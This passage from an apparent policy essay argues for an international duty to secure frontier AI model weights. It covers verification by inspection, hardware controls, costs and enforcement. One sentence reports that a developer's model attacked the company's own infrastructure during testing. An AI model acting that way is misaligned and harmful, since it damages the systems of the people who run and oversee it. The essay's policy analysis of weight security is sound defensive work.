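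Incentives may be shifting towards agreement. As Chinese models improve, China gains less from stealing American models and has more to lose if its own are stolen. The New Indian Express reports that each country has recently accused the other of stealing AI capabilities. Two sources told Reuters that Chinese officials are also deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. The officials mainly feared that Washington would use it this way, but a criminal with a stolen copy could do the same.

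The United States has its own reason to hesitate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested that strong security for weights and strict chip controls might let Washington control frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while. That is harder to believe now that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind.

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced commits either country to secure its models. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI, AsiaOne reports. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke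 reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

### Showing that weights are secure without revealing them

Each party would want some assurance that the others were keeping their word. Nobody can prove that a theft has not happened, but inspectors could check the protections around a declared model without reading it:

1. The company calculates a hash of the weights, a short number that identifies the file but does not reveal its contents, and gives it to the inspectors.
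2. Inspectors examine every connection out of the building and measure how fast data can leave.
3. Testers try to steal a dummy file, and the inspectors learn whether it got out.
4. The inspectors seal the devices that limit outgoing data and return unannounced to check the seals.

The hash would let the company prove later that the file in the building was the model it had declared, but it would not reveal a second copy elsewhere. Inspectors might find one through interviews and whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart consider likely to be effective and useful for checking many kinds of claim.

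A visit could also teach a rival's spies how to break in. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing a mock-up that has the same equipment as the real site, then checking only that the real site uses the same sealed parts. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar difficulty. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts developed devices that could measure plutonium from weapons and display only whether it passed. The devices showed that such a check was possible, but the countries never used the scheme.

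The nuclear convention leaves security entirely to each state. It has no compulsory foreign inspections, and no state has to share information that would endanger its sites. Countries can invite experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to review their protections. An AI agreement might have to start the same way.

Hardware could eventually do some of the inspectors' work:

| Proposal | What it could show | What is missing |
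|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | That a chip runs only software both sides approved, on the declared model | Current chips may not withstand a state's attack |
| Chips that report their location | That declared chips have stayed roughly where they should be | Someone who extracts a chip's secret key could fake its location |
| A secure processor beside each chip | That the chip is doing the work its owner declared | Engineers still have to design and test it, and then add it to existing chips |
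| Tamper-resistant storage for weights | That nobody can copy the weights out of the device | Developers still have to design and build it |

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years. But they found that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied needed years of research first. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed confidential computing and even protocols for auditing AI companies as work to be done.

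A limit on how fast data can move between groups of chips looks more practical. Scher and Thiergart propose it to stop a state from secretly combining many sites for one large training run. They think it would require physical access but only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would not have to see any code. The limit would also slow a thief trying to send weights out. It suits a finished model that answers in text far better than one in training, when the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data.

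Some forms of verification depend on the security they are supposed to establish. For example, inspectors could check a company's account of its computing by repeating part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but the sides would first have to agree that it was safe from each other's hackers. Physical inspection avoids much of that problem and could begin as soon as governments let inspectors in.

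### Who would bear the cost

Strict security would favour companies and countries that are already ahead. In the earlier example, protecting weights at SL4 cost a company an extra $500 million. That is 1.25 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. Governments that already resent the nuclear powers' special status may see strict security as another way for the countries that got ahead first to keep others out.

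Governments could reduce the burden on smaller developers by sharing secure data centres with them, and the automatic expiry would spare any company that is still catching up. A newcomer with a model at the frontier would still face the full cost. This is hard to avoid, because a thief can do as much damage with a small company's model as with a large one's.

Open-weight developers have a deeper objection, which is that a government could use the duty as a first step towards banning the publication of models. If theft of a model is dangerous enough to concern other countries, publishing the same model is at least as dangerous, since everyone then gets it. A duty that covers theft but permits publication may therefore look inconsistent. This objection would matter more to China than to most countries. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports analysts' warnings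 that a change in the rules may be imminent, and *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (FDD, 2026) describes a government torn between spreading its models and containing their dangers.

A partial answer is that a developer that keeps its model secret can still test it, warn software makers and decide whether release is safe, whereas a theft takes that choice away. Some Chinese developers now use the time before release in this way. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax held back some abilities of its M4 model from the public version after the model attacked the company's own infrastructure in tests. But supporters of a duty should admit that their argument also bears on publication, and say where they would draw the line.

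Poorer countries have the most to lose if the danger threshold is set in the wrong place. Many of their companies and universities rely on free models because they cannot afford American ones, and these countries would have little say in an agreement between the leading AI countries. They would have more reason to support the agreement if it explicitly protected the release of models below the threshold. It could also offer them funded help with security, as Resolution 1540 does, and access to the leading countries' models for defending their own networks.

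### Double standards and enforcement

Governments that themselves spy would be asking others to respect secrets. In 2014, citing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked, the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had broken into the network of the Chinese company Huawei. American officials distinguish spying for national security from stealing to help a company. A country that is spied on may not care about the difference, and AI makes it harder to see.

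This hypocrisy is a serious problem for a promise not to steal. It is less serious for a duty to protect, because a state that steals AI secrets can still sincerely want other states to guard dangerous ones. The duty is also easier to verify, since inspectors can examine a building but not an intelligence service's intentions.

Enforcement would still be weak. No court could force China or the United States to secure a data centre, and each would suspect the other of signing without intending to comply. Each can also use security agreements as leverage in the race between them. Countries would therefore have to enforce the duty mainly through domestic law. A country whose regulator can test and fine companies has some protection even if other countries cheat. Even without a treaty, the EU already requires adequate security for its most powerful models.

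Even if countries protect AI secrets mostly through domestic law, an international agreement is still useful. The main reason is that companies and ministers resist costs that their rivals avoid. An agreement gives them some assurance that their rivals will pay too, but only if they can see whether those rivals comply. A duty without inspections or published test results would add little to the laws that countries could pass anyway.

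### Smaller agreements

An agreement among allies would be much easier to reach. It would need far fewer than 138 members because only a few countries have companies at the frontier. The United States could begin with Britain, Japan and other partners that host American models or make the equipment those models depend on. These countries already share intelligence, so they could more easily exchange warnings and admit each other's testers. The members could keep covered weights out of any country that had not accepted the same minimum security standards.

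Such an agreement would not bind China and would mostly regulate American companies. It would still close a gap in security if copies of American models are stored in allied countries with weaker protection. Members would also learn which clauses work before asking a rival to accept them.

The United States and China could meanwhile cooperate against thieves whom neither controls. When a criminal group steals a dangerous model, either country could use their new incident channel to send a short notice describing what the model can do. Neither side would have to reveal its defences or stop spying. The channel would be less useful if each suspected the other of the theft, so they should agree in advance that sending a notice is not an accusation.

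Countries might be able to use Resolution 1540 as it stands. Its "related materials" include technology on a country's own control list that someone could use to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a model could help someone develop these weapons, a government could put its weights on the list and argue that the resolution requires the government to secure them. Other countries might reject this reading, and it would not cover models that are dangerous only because they are good at hacking. But this approach needs no new treaty or Security Council vote, so a single government could try it next year.
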